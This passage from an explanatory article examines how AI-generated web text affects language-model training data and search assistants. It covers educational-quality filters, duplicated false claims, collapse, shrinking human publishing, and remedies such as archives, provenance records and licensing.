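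Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three filters, including the one that Penedo and colleagues had trained on Llama 3's ratings. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with Penedo and colleagues' filter and by slightly more with the other two. Between 5% and 7% of the pages, depending on the filter, scored too low to be included until they were rewritten.

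Some of those pages may have deserved to pass, because a clearer explanation can be more educational even if it contains no new facts. To check the ratings behind the filters, the researchers had students rate 100 pages by the same criteria. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The gap is probably smaller for typical pages, because the researchers had picked pages on which rewriting made a large difference.

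*It's All Training* (2026) used Penedo and colleagues' filter to score 100 English documents from each of six training sets. A fully synthetic set scored highest, while FineWeb averaged only 1.21.

A filter that keeps AI text at even a modestly higher rate than human text would increase the AI share of a training set. If 24% of pages contain AI text, and a filter keeps 9% of human pages but 15% of AI ones, about 34% of the pages it keeps will contain AI text. The real effect could be smaller, because most web pages with AI text don't read like Wikipedia, and these studies didn't measure how many content farm articles pass the filters. These filters also don't check facts. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found a page of machine-made nonsense in FineWeb, and recommends checking whether text is correct or where it came from.

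### Lost variety and repeated errors

AI text could make later models less varied without making them worse on average. A model that can no longer handle a minor dialect or describe an unusual repair method loses little accuracy on tests, because few questions cover such things. Kang and colleagues found that ordinary web text covered a wider vocabulary than their synthetic sets, though training on it didn't produce the best models. A model trained on a narrower set can therefore score higher on the usual tests.

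False claims are a separate problem because copying makes them more common. Suppose twenty AI news sites had each reworded the invented story that Coca-Cola threatened to stop sponsoring the Super Bowl. FineWeb's builders removed duplicates by looking for pages that were at least 75% alike in their five-word sequences. The rewordings would be far less alike than that, so all twenty could stay in the dataset, and a model would see the claim twenty times. A person who traced the story to its origin would count them as one source, but a training set has no record of which site copied which.

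An AI search assistant faces the same problem when it reads several pages before answering. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) simulates content farms by pairing 20 AI-written articles with ten real pages found through Google for each of 1,000 questions. If the search results included all of these pages, the assistant would read two AI articles for every real page. If it treats agreement between pages as confirmation, it can become more confident in a claim that only one person made.

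### Fewer people publishing what they know

Research on collapse mostly takes the supply of human text for granted. Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no new human data after the first generation, and tested how well each model still matched the original data. A model could pass that test forever without containing any information about events after its first training set. New human text also protects against collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites research showing that regularly adding real data prevents it.

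Stack Overflow shows how AI answers could reduce the supply of human-written answers. Most of its visitors used to come from Google, and some of the people who came for an answer presumably stayed to write one. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead doesn't post the question, so nobody answers it in public, and later models can't learn from the answer. This matters most for new software, since older pages don't cover it. A chatbot can sometimes work out the answer from the software's manual or code, but not if the problem appears only when people use the software.

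Publishers have a financial reason to write less, since AI Overviews take many of the clicks that pay for their articles. Agarwal and Sen's experiment measured the lost clicks but not whether publishers then wrote fewer articles. People still write roughly half of new English articles, but that share doesn't show whether the number they write is falling.

### Archives, provenance records and licences

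The simplest protection is to keep text from before 2022, almost none of which came from language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say the leading AI companies have already collected such text, and Common Crawl's public archive goes back to 2007. Keeping this text preserves rare facts and styles that might otherwise disappear. But the archive also contains spam, content farm articles and poor machine translations, and it gets more out of date every year.

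Newer text needs some other proof of where it came from. A provenance record lists who published a text, when, and how they wrote it. A crawler can record the date independently, but the rest depends on the publisher's honesty. The owners of *Space Daily* invented a NASA engineer to sign their articles, and they could just as easily have claimed that she wrote them without AI. Records are therefore most useful when they come from publishers who would lose a valuable reputation if caught lying. Relying on those publishers would favour large news sites and leave out many honest small ones, such as a hobbyist's site about repairing old tractors.

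AI companies can also pay to license text. The company then knows where the text came from, and the publisher gets income that doesn't depend on clicks, so licences could help pay for new reporting, which archives and provenance records can't do. Licences are less likely to help people who answer questions online for free, unless the site that hosts the answers shares the money. Publishers are also in a weaker position because AI news sites can reword a newspaper's investigation and put it on the open web within hours, for about 5 cents a version, and a company without a licence can collect the facts from those versions.
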